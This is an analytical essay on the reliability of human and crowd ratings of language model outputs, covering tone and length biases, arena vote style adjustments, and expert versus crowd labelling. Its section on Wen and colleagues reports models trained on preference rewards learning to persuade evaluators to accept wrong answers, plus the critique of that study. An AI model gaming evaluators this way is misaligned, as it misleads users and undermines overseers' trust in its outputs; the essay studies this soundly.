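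An advantage of artificial errors is that the researchers know where they are. The errors here were also obvious, which makes the crowd's performance look worse. A rater could doubt advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day, for example, without using a search engine. But GPT-4 inserted these errors on request, and the long and short answers contained the same ones, whereas real models may make more or fewer errors when they write longer answers. The experiment shows that length can outweigh obvious errors in a crowd's ratings, but not how often this changes the ranking of real models.

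### Tone reverses the crowd's ranking

Hosking and colleagues studied errors that models made on their own. They asked five models to summarize news articles, describe products and explain how to do everyday tasks, and added hidden instructions about tone. These told the model to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, to be authoritative and persuasive, as if very knowledgeable, to use simple language, or to use complex language. A fifth set of answers had no added instruction. The models were Llama 2 13B, Falcon 40B, MPT 30B and two versions of Cohere's Command, all from 2023.

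The experiment produced 1,500 answers. Crowdworkers marked whether each had factual errors, and the researchers did the same for a sample of 300. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the main results leave out refusals. The table shows the percentage of the remaining answers that each group marked as factually wrong.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
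|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

In the first three rows, the crowd rated assertive answers the most accurate and cautious ones the least, while the researchers ranked them in the opposite order. A developer who relied on the crowd to choose among the three tones would pick the one with the most errors.

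Comparing the two columns also shows roughly how many errors the crowd missed. Even if every answer the crowd marked as wrong really was wrong, it caught only about 57% of the flawed answers in the cautious group, 21% in the ordinary group and 9% in the assertive group.

Complexity had no such effect. Both groups marked more errors in simple answers than in complex ones, although the crowd saw little difference between them. A confident tone did much more to hide errors in this experiment, even though people may well associate long words with knowledge.

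Some of the crowd's misses come from the way the researchers combined verdicts. In their main set-up, four workers judged each answer and the majority decided, with a two-two split counting as half an error. Suppose each worker independently notices 30% of the flawed answers. The chance that at least three of the four notice a particular one is about 8%, and the chance of an even split is about 26%. The combined verdicts would then catch

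0.08 + 0.26/2 ≈ 0.21

of the flawed answers, which matches the rate for ordinary answers. Individual workers may therefore have been somewhat better than the table suggests. Here, majority voting would have silenced the minority who noticed an error.

### The researchers' own labels

The researchers were neither neutral judges nor specialists in the topics. If they were stricter with confident answers, they could have exaggerated the effect of tone.

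The researchers would have had to be very strict to create the whole gap. Even if a third of the errors they marked in assertive answers were false alarms, the true rate would still be about 16%, seven times the crowd's figure. The ranking of the three tones by error rate is less certain because each sample was small. The percentages fit 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. Two or three answers could account for the difference between ordinary and assertive answers, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between cautious and assertive answers about one time in ten. There is stronger evidence that the crowd missed more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. The researchers' figure exceeded the crowd's by 22 percentage points for assertive answers and 5 for cautious ones.

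Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious answers also tended to be shorter, and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Leaving out refusals may have removed some of the hardest requests from the cautious group. Both would help explain why cautious answers had fewer errors, but not why crowdworkers thought they had more.

### Why factual errors cost so little in an overall score

In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues measured how much different faults lowered an overall score. They used 900 texts, some by four models and some by people. From one group's marks out of five and another group's checks for ten kinds of error, they fitted an equation of the form

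score = constant − w₁ × refusal − w₂ × factual error − …

in which each error counts as 1 if the workers marked it and 0 if they did not. Each weight w is the expected loss of marks when that error is present and the others stay the same. The method they used, Lasso regression, shrinks the weights and sets the weakest to zero.

Refusing a reasonable request had the largest weight. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request had much smaller weights. Four kinds of error, including harmful content and bad grammar, had no weight, but they were very rare, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much raters minded them.

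A factual error takes effort to find, unlike a refusal. That alone would explain much of the difference, since raters can't mark an answer down for an error they missed. The regression also understates how much raters dislike errors they know about, because it relied on crowdworkers to identify the texts with factual errors. If they missed as many as in the tone experiment, about one in six of the texts they passed as accurate contained an error, so the regression compared texts marked as having errors with a group that also had some.

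This correction matters less to anyone using the scores to compare models. Raters deduct only some marks for a factual error they notice and none for one they overlook, so in both cases accuracy has less influence on the final score.

Asking raters to look for errors first gave accuracy more influence on their overall scores. In almost every case, the scores of workers who had first gone through the list of errors were more closely related to the errors than the scores of workers who had not seen it. A checklist can therefore change what an overall score measures, but the score still won't reflect errors that the rater misses.

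Workers using the checklist were told to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, so the off-topic decoys should have seemed no less accurate to them than other texts by the same models. But they marked the decoys as factually wrong more often, which looks like the halo effect.

Overall scores also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68 in the tone experiment. Good answers may simply sound more confident, so this doesn't show that confidence caused the higher scores. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, whose training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. This is preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes models more assertive, but the models differed in many other ways. A better test would compare one model before and after such training.

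### Raters before and after preference training

Wen and colleagues ran that kind of test with Llama 2 7B. They gave the model questions about long passages, each with two possible answers, and it had to choose one and argue for it. They then trained it further on ratings predicted by a reward model. They built one reward model from people's judgements of answers and arguments on this same task, and another from general votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots.

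The evaluators were 35 people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The paper calls them experts, but their expertise was in reading and answering questions, not in the subjects of the passages. Each evaluator saw the question, the passage, the two possible answers and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Evaluators did not know whether the argument came from the model before or after the extra training. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

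These raters were more careful than an ordinary crowd, because Wen and colleagues had started with 45 people and dropped those who did badly in a practice round, especially anyone who simply agreed with the model. The reference answers were more reliable than in the other two studies, because three to five people had settled each one without a time limit.

In a second experiment, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own examples. The gold label came from automatic tests, 34 per problem on average. For this experiment, the researchers designed a simple reward rule to imitate human checking, which required the program to pass the two easiest tests.

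In the table, missed errors are wrong answers or programs that evaluators accepted. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues counted missed errors only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Missed errors, before | Missed errors, after | All mistaken verdicts, before | All mistaken verdicts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
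| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The rate at which evaluators missed errors rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. With the task-specific reward, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose by 6.0 points, while the share that were correct barely changed. For programming, acceptance rose by 14.3 points, again with little change in correctness.

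With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. About half of the model's answers were correct, so these figures imply that acceptance of correct answers fell from about 55% to 48% while acceptance of wrong ones rose to 65%. With the Chatbot Arena reward, evaluators seem to have become more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers.

With the task-specific reward, 71% of evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's answers than on the original's (p = 0.003), so the change was not due to a few gullible people. Evaluators did not try less hard either. They used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

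Evaluators had only three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Evaluators could look for a relevant paragraph but couldn't read the whole text. Even before the extra training, they were wrong 42.9% of the time. The results therefore apply best to raters under similar time pressure. They don't show how the same people would have done with an hour, or how specialists who already knew the material would have done.

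### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with how the model was trained. The program cut each passage off after 482 tokens during training. Using GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, they estimated that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Training under those conditions was unlikely to make the model more accurate and strongly encouraged persuasive arguments.

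Chandna and colleagues reran the question-answering experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. In a set-up close to the original, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. Their trained models also chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The researchers then switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, restored the full passages and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

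To isolate the effect of the missing text, they kept the newer model but went back to the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The shortened passages therefore explain why the model couldn't learn the task, while the change of model or the added reasoning must explain some of the other differences.

The rerun did not include human evaluators or the task-specific reward that produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%. The same problem probably affected that reward, since it also worked without the passage. For programming, the critics found that the training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not repeat the experiment. The original team replied that it had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators also lack the time to check everything. The critics point out that the original paper does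 not mention this.

A control experiment in the original paper, in which Wen and colleagues trained a model with a reward for actual correctness, fits the critics' explanation fairly well. The model's accuracy improved, and missed errors rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. When the reward depends on whether an answer is correct, training is less likely to reinforce convincing wrong answers.

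The critique weakens this experiment's evidence that ordinary preference training makes models misleading, but it weakens the finding about raters much less. The evaluators had the full passages, a reason to be accurate and a fixed amount of time, yet they accepted far more of one set of wrong answers than of another set to the same questions. The number they accepted depended heavily on how the model argued for its answers, regardless of how it had learned to argue that way.

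### Newer models and trained lawyers

More recent studies overlap with these experiments without repeating them. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model, to produce answers at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks, and asked practising lawyers to judge them. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience thought the differences resembled those in the work of junior lawyers.

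When the lawyers compared two answers side by side, their choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time. When they scored answers against a detailed list of criteria, the scores matched it 54.2% of the time, little better than guessing. The list included deductions for invented facts, along with points for structure, style and substance.

Yang and colleagues' result complicates Wu and Aji's advice to replace overall judgements with separate scores, because it shows that breaking a judgement into parts doesn't always make it more reliable, even for people who know the field. But Yang and colleagues varied general quality and did not plant factual errors, so their result does not show that lawyers would find more false statements by comparing whole answers. Raters need to check a claim about what a statute says against the statute, whether they compare whole answers or give separate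 scores.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations, and that fluent writing and citations could hide factual mistakes. The evaluators also described the mental workload as overwhelming, which may have affected their verdicts. The study recommends larger and more varied samples, including lay users and specialists, so it supports the earlier findings but doesn't give a good estimate of the size of the effects.

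Some evidence on length comes from a newer model than those in the three main experiments. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in longer explanations, and their work included trivia answers from GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. Participants estimated whether an answer was correct, so a general liking for detail is less likely to explain the result than if they had given an overall score.

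Current models make fewer factual errors than the models in these experiments, and few of their mistakes are as silly as Floga. A typical answer should therefore be safer to trust, but the remaining errors are probably harder for crowdworkers to spot, because a rater who doesn't know the subject has less reason to check each claim when nearly all of the answer is correct.

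## What public preference votes reveal about style

The experiments with planted errors and altered tone used the researchers' own questions and at most a few hundred raters. Public voting sites, where anyone can put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better answer, have collected hundreds of thousands of votes. These votes show which features of style tend to win when people ask their own questions, but not how often people miss a false claim, because nobody marks which answers are true.

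### How the sites collect votes

The best-known site is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues report in *Chatbot Arena* that it gathered more than 240,000 votes within months of opening. Voting works much as it does on SciArena, but visitors can ask about any subject. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so voters can't favor a famous brand.

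Search Arena is an offshoot for models that search the web. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed about 12,000 votes from its first seven weeks. They treat the winning answer as the one that better suited the person who asked, not necessarily the correct one. Three experts judged 100 of the same pairs and, excluding ties, agreed with the user's choice 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

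Letting people ask their own questions makes the votes realistic, but people often ask because they don't know the answer, so they may not recognize a wrong one without looking it up. Many voters also want more than accuracy. In Search Arena, 19.3% of prompts asked for a specific fact, and the rest asked for things like analysis, recommendations and creative writing.

### Adding style to the ranking model

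A ranking based on votes alone gives models full credit for length and layout. The usual way to adjust for this comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that then ran Chatbot Arena. It adds style terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = (skill of A − skill of B) + γ × (length difference) + other style terms

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, so zero means A is equally likely to win or lose. The other terms cover differences in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. If longer answers win more often than the models' skills can explain, γ (gamma) is positive, and models that usually write long answers lose rating points. "Skill" here just means whatever wins votes apart from the listed features.

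LMSYS counts length in tokens and measures the difference relative to the total:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) than between answers of 20 and 40 (0.33). The last step is to normalize this figure. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method and specifies that the figure is standardized over all pairs of answers. One unit is then one standard deviation, or roughly a typical gap in relative length between two answers on that site. If the standard deviation were 0.25, an answer of 500 tokens would be one unit longer than an answer of 300.

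In LMSYS's model of Chatbot Arena votes, answer length had a coefficient of 0.249, far above lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019). When LMSYS left length out, the coefficients for lists, headings and bold text rose to 0.111, 0.044 and 0.056, presumably because longer answers also tend to have more formatting. When the model included all four features, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first. According to Huang and colleagues, the site has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025.

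### What the length coefficients are worth

If two models have equal skill and their answers differ only in length, by one unit, the log-odds equals γ and the longer answer wins with probability 1/(1 + e^−γ). For Chatbot Arena, γ is 0.25, so the longer answer wins about 56.2% of the time. The table also gives the lead in Elo points that would produce the same win rate.

| Site | Length coefficient | Longer answer wins | Equivalent lead |
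|---|---|---|---|
| SciArena | 0.141 | 53.5% | 24 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.25 | 56.2% | 43 points |
| Search Arena | 0.33 | 58.2% | 57 points |

These advantages are modest for a single vote, but they apply to every vote involving a long-winded model, and they grow with the difference in length. At a difference of two units, the longer answer in Chatbot Arena would win about 62% of the time.

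Simple counts of how often the longer answer wins can suggest a much larger effect of length than a ranking model does. Huang and colleagues ran a voting site in October 2026 for chatbots that ten AI agents had trained, and in the first round the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. The ranking model's length coefficient was only 0.169, which gives the longer answer a 54.2% chance of winning when the chatbots are equally skilled. One likely reason for the gap is that the better-liked chatbots also wrote longer answers. The ranking model attributes much of their success to skill or formatting.

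### Why expertise alone can't explain the gap

SciArena's voters are researchers, and its length coefficient is the lowest of the three sites. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their site has less length bias and yields more reliable votes. They may be right, and this would fit the idea that people who know a subject rely less on surface cues, but the sites differ in several other ways that could also lower the coefficient.

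One difference between SciArena and other voting sites is formatting. Zhao and colleagues told the models to write plain text, then had another model remove any remaining formatting and standardize the citations, so long answers on SciArena couldn't win votes with headings and bold type. On other sites, the length coefficient can include some of the appeal of formatting. This made only a small difference in Chatbot Arena, where the coefficient was 0.267 when LMSYS ignored formatting and 0.249 when it accounted for it.

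The type of question probably matters more than who votes. In Search Arena, where the general public votes, the length coefficient was 0.334 across all prompts but 0.156 for prompts that asked for a specific fact, nearly as low as the coefficient for SciArena's researchers. Such prompts don't explain SciArena's low coefficient, because its users mostly asked for explanations and overviews of research.

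The unit of length can also vary from site to site. Suppose the standard deviation of relative length were 0.25 in Chatbot Arena but only 0.10 in SciArena. A 500-token answer competing with a 300-token one would be one unit longer in Chatbot Arena, with a 56.2% chance of winning, and 2.5 units longer in SciArena, with a 58.7% chance. SciArena's researchers would then be more swayed by length than Chatbot Arena's voters. These standard deviations are invented, but SciArena's answers may well be closer in length because both models get the same prompt and the same papers.

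Chance and the mix of models can also change the coefficient. Huang and colleagues first obtained 0.169 (95% interval −0.036 to 0.370), then 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) in a second round of voting later in October 2026, on new versions of the same ten chatbots. The difference is larger than the one between SciArena and Search Arena, although the intervals overlap. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers and members of the public would have to vote on the same pairs of answers.

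### Citations that win votes

In Search Arena, voters favored answers with more citations. The coefficient was 0.209, equivalent to a 55.2% win rate against an equally skilled model. Miroyan and colleagues then used a language model to compare the claims in about 800 conversations with the web pages they cited. Voters favored answers with more irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) almost as much as answers with more supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

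Some of the irrelevant citations were close to relevant, such as a page on a related topic or a source that supported a slightly weaker claim. Voters would have needed to open the page and read it closely to notice. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a link, so it is plausible that many voters favoured answers for having citations without checking them.

SciArena's voters seem to have been more discerning about citations than Search Arena's. The number of citations had a coefficient of only 0.039. In a sample of 3,000 votes, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155 and unsupportive ones −0.154, which correspond to win rates of 53.9% and 46.2%. Researchers may already know the cited papers, or what a paper on the topic is likely to have found. The comparison with Search Arena isn't exact, though, because Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradictory citations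 in one category, and voters may have objected mainly to the contradictory ones.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, took a closer look at 12,249 SciArena votes. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured with Shannon entropy:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites one paper four times has a diversity of 0, and an answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. A one-standard-deviation lead in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation lead in the total number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. The researchers found the same pattern in a second set of 169 votes from annotators who had or were studying for doctorates.

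This seems to contradict the small positive coefficient for citation count that Zhao and colleagues found on the same site. Answers with more citations usually draw on more sources, so in a model that includes only citation count, the coefficient probably also reflects the effect of source diversity. When diversity is held constant, extra citations are mostly repeats, which make an answer harder to read and add no new evidence.

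Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the citations supported the claims, so their result can't show that voters rewarded accuracy. In the smaller set of votes, annotators penalized answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list, but a reader can spot that fault without opening any of the sources.

### The French votes

The largest of these studies to look beyond length and formatting uses votes from Compar:IA, a site the French government opened in October 2024. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models. They measured formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. Their vocabulary measure is the share of distinct words in each stretch of 50 words, which hardly depends on an answer's total length.

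In a statistical model that included all these features, a one-standard-deviation lead in bold text raised the odds of winning by 11.0%, which moves the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6% between equally skilled language models. The same lead in length raised the odds by 8.3%, and in vocabulary variety by 16.8%. These figures can't be compared with Chatbot Arena's coefficients because Zilinskas and colleagues standardized the plain difference between two answers rather than the relative difference.

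Extra length raised the odds by 44.6% among answers shorter than the median, compared with 6.3% among longer ones. This would be consistent with voters disliking answers that are too brief to be useful, which is hard to call a bias. Bold text raised the odds by 15.8% when people voted after one question, but by only 3.1% when they had continued the conversation. Perhaps voters rely less on layout once they have seen more of what a model can do, but people choose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

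Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The site's live ranking adjusts for length and formatting, which in July 2026 moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. To see whether adjustment makes the order more accurate, Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with scores on tests that don't use votes. The table shows three of the comparisons, where a correlation of 1 would mean an identical order.

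| Capability measure | Models compared | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |

Adjustment did not bring the ranking closer to the capability measures. The ranking's correlation with all seven measures fell slightly after the formatting adjustment, and its correlation with six of the seven fell after the full one. None of the changes was statistically significant, so the results don't show that adjustment made the ranking worse. The Epoch comparison also left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, so it can't show whether the most striking changes in rank were justified.

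These tests are an imperfect standard for factual accuracy, since a model can do well on difficult science questions and still get details wrong in everyday advice. But if style had been hiding large differences in ability, removing its influence should have improved the match with at least some of the tests by more than chance.

### The Llama 4 dispute

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the announcement on his blog. The version that people could download was different.

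LMArena responded that Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). The site changed its policies, added the downloadable version to the ranking and published more than 2,000 of the disputed votes with the answers. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental model's answers in this data were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, and SciArena's researchers ranked it 37th of 38 models.

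The episode shows that a developer can produce a version of a model that does far better in public votes than the one it releases. It is unclear how much of the advantage came from style, because Meta could have changed other things when it customized the model. Comparing the same answers with and without the emoticons and formatting would test this more directly.

Style adjustment corrects only for the features on its list, and the original list had no term for emoji. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji and emotional tone, but developers can still gain from any appealing feature that the ranking model doesn't yet measure. Since September 2025, LMArena has labelled a model's score "preliminary" if the model collected votes anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes come in (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2025).

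### Bias or a sign of quality

A positive length coefficient may mean that voters reward padding, in which case adjusting for length removes a bias. But longer answers may also explain more and leave out less, and then the adjustment penalizes models for being useful. Both explanations would produce the same votes and so the same coefficient. LMSYS acknowledged this problem from the start, giving the example of a reasoning question where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and better. Emotional tone raises the same problem, since Arena notes that good answers may sound more positive.

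Some evidence suggests that voters want content more than length. Hou and colleagues analyzed votes from SciArena, accounting for how much of an answer's content was missing from the other answer. A one-standard-deviation lead in such content raised the chance of winning by 4.2 percentage points, and length no longer had a significant effect. Zhao and colleagues had earlier found a positive effect of length in SciArena votes without accounting for this difference in content. But the measure compares the meaning of answers without checking their accuracy, so an invented fact counts as extra content just as a real one does.

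An experiment in Chatbot Arena suggests that votes respond to factual substance. Miroyan and colleagues entered one Gemini model in two versions, with and without web search, and hid the citations so they couldn't sway voters. Across all 544 votes, the two versions did about equally well, but voters preferred the one with web search when the prompt asked for a specific fact (p = 0.012). Searching probably made those answers more accurate, but it also tended to add exact dates and figures, which could impress voters whether or not those details were correct.

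The RSI Arena experiment illustrates how hard it is to separate the two explanations. After the first round, each AI agent received the votes on its chatbot and had three more days to train it. The chatbot that gained most went from a typical answer of 61 tokens, or a few sentences, to one of 508. Its adjusted rating rose from 207 points below a reference model to 35 below. Some of this was probably real improvement, since an answer that short leaves out a lot. But across all ten chatbots, changes in adjusted rating had no clear relation to changes in test scores (correlation −0.19).

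Even a perfect adjustment for length and formatting would not turn votes into a measure of accuracy. The "skill" term would still include the effects of any features not listed, such as a confident tone, which made crowdworkers overlook errors in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, and running experiments that randomly vary an answer's presentation while keeping its content fixed. Such experiments would show how much style affects votes, but finding out whether votes go to true answers would also require checking the claims.

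## The same text rated by specialists, crowdworkers and language models

Public votes can't isolate the effect of expertise, because each site attracts different voters with different questions. Researchers can isolate it better by giving the same text to several groups of raters. But if specialists also get clearer instructions, more time or better evidence than crowdworkers, any of these could explain why their verdicts differ.

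### Professional translators and the crowd

Researchers in machine translation faced this problem before chatbots became popular. At WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, people score the entries. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues collected new ratings of leading entries from 2020 and of human translations, for English to German and Chinese to English.

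The team used three kinds of rating. Crowdworkers scored each segment of text from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Six professional translators for each language pair used the same scale. Six other professionals marked up to five errors per segment, with 5 points for most major errors, 1 for most minor ones and 0.1 for minor punctuation slips. The segment's score was the sum of these points. All the raters could read the rest of the document.

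The table shows five of the ten Chinese-to-English translations, with their ranks in brackets. More error points mean a worse translation.

| Translation | Crowd score | Professional score | Professional error points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) | 3.43 (1st) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.62 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) | 5.03 (3rd) |
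| THUNLP (machine) | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) | 5.34 (7th) |
| Online-B (machine) | 4.83 (10th) | 3.89 (10th) | 5.85 (10th) |

The crowdworkers ranked a machine translation system first and a human translator seventh. Professionals who used the same scale ranked both human translators above every machine. The professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowdworkers gave one, but most random errors by crowdworkers should cancel out across 2,000 segments. The two groups probably differed in pay and experience as well as skill, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

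Marking errors instead of giving scores made almost no difference to the professionals' ranking. For Chinese to English, the order was the same apart from one tie. For English to German, only the sixth and seventh places changed. Different professionals did each task, so the rankings didn't match just because the same people did both. The new ranking therefore came almost entirely from the change of raters.

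The error marks still suggest what the crowd overlooked. In both language pairs, accuracy errors account for about three-quarters of the point gap between the best human translation and the best machine translation. Accuracy here means faithfulness to the original text, which a fluent translation can lack.

WMT's official English-to-German raters, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked one of the three human translations last out of ten, while Freitag and colleagues' professionals ranked it third. Expertise can't fully explain the difference, since some of the official raters were translators too. The official raters also used a 0–100 scale, gave an average of less than half a valid rating per segment, and rated different documents for different systems, any of which could have changed the ranking.

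*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) treats the choice of raters, the surrounding text they see and the reference translation they compare against as separate influences. An expert who sees only isolated sentences can't catch some errors, such as a name translated differently in two paragraphs. According to the paper, the early studies in favour of crowd ratings tested weaker systems, so their results may not hold for better ones. The same could be true of chatbots, since errors get harder to notice as the rest of the text improves.

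### Summaries and a second set of instructions

Summaries are closer to chatbot answers, and one standard measure of them is factual consistency, or whether the article supports what the summary asserts. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), five crowdworkers and three experts scored 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 for consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance.

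One article was about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover. Experts gave 2.0 for consistency to a summary that said the incident "was caught on a manhole cover". They gave another summary, which said it was "caught on camera camera camera", 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, because the repetition was ugly but didn't change the facts. The crowd gave the first summary 3.4 for consistency and the second 3.2, so it rated the one with the factual error slightly higher. The crowd's four scores for the second summary were all between 2.8 and 3.2, while the experts' ranged from 1.7 to 5.0.

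Fabbri and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the difference, but it also appears in the full data, where crowd and expert scores were almost uncorrelated. The crowdworkers still agreed with each other moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.492, compared with 0.413 for the experts in a first round of scoring. A researcher who had only those two figures might have trusted the crowd more.

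The experts then received new instructions and scored again. *HaRiM+* (2022) notes that this raised their agreement and gives it as a reason to use their scores and ignore the crowd's. The final comparison therefore changes both the raters and their instructions, so it can't show how the crowdworkers would have done if they had also received new instructions and scored again.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, recalculated agreement on the published scores and got an alpha of 0.584 for the experts and 0.496 for the crowd. However, pairs of crowdworkers gave the same score more often than pairs of experts did, 65.6% of the time compared with 60.4%. Alpha corrects for chance agreement and treats scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5, so it can rank the groups differently from raw percentage agreement.

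### Rechecking labels that models disputed

Nahum and colleagues' main experiment used yes-or-no judgements of factual consistency. They took 160 examples from each of four public datasets, which covered news summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and claims based on Wikipedia. Each example had a source text, a second text and an existing human label of whether the two were consistent. The researchers asked GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 for verdicts, using four differently worded prompts for each model, and averaged the results.

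The models' combined verdict contradicted the existing label in about 182 of the 640 examples. Two of the researchers acted as experts and judged these disputed examples without seeing either label. They worked separately, then discussed the examples they disagreed on. Their decisions imply that the models were right in about 46% of the disputes and the existing labels in the other 54%. The models were right in about 62% of the disputes over dialogue and 28% of those over paraphrases. They were right in over two-thirds of the disputes where they were more than 95% confident.

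Some of the errors in the existing labels were simple oversights. One source text mentioned a man named David and "his twin Charles", and the original annotators accepted a paraphrase that changed this to "his twin father Charles". A reader can spot the mistake by comparing the sentences word by word, without knowing anything about David. The researchers' advantage as experts was therefore their familiarity with the task, and this experiment provides little evidence about the value of subject knowledge.

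The two researchers who settled the disputes couldn't favour the models if they didn't know which verdict was the models'. But they rechecked only the disputes and assumed that any label the models agreed with was correct. Under this rule, the models' combined score could not fall, and it rose from about 72% to 85%. If the models and the existing labels were both wrong in 5% of the 458 undisputed examples, there would be 23 hidden errors and the true score would be about 81%. The researchers could have estimated the number of such errors by rechecking a random sample of the undisputed examples.

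The corrections also changed the models' ranking. GPT-4 rose from third to first of nine, and DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on the original datasets, fell from second to eighth. DeBERTa-v3 had probably learned the annotators' mistakes and scored higher on the original labels by repeating them.

### What the crowdworkers missed

Nahum and colleagues also had three crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk judge each of 400 examples, using the same source texts as the experts. The crowdworkers' kappa was 0.07, close to chance. By majority vote, they called 75.8% of the examples consistent, compared with about 37% under the existing labels.

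Crowd verdicts were unreliable even when unanimous. Of the examples that all three workers judged consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the existing label and the final gold label.

The experts judged only disputed examples, which are harder, and their kappa was 0.49 before discussion and 0.85 afterwards. On disputed examples, the crowd's kappa was about zero and GPT-4's was 0.57. GPT-4's figure measures how consistently one model answered four versions of the same question, rather than agreement between four separate judges.

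Low effort and little training could explain much of the crowd's poor performance. Workers had at most six minutes per example, and those whose work the researchers approved took about three. The researchers rejected 49.2% of submissions, often because the written explanation was meaningless, copied or contradicted the verdict. They deliberately kept the entry requirements low (at least 50 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate) because they wanted to study ordinary workers rather than trained ones.

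Workers who rated more examples tended to be more accurate. Practice may have improved them, or careful people may have been more willing to continue. Either way, a developer could select and train a better crowd than this one, and crowds do much better in some kinds of news checking.

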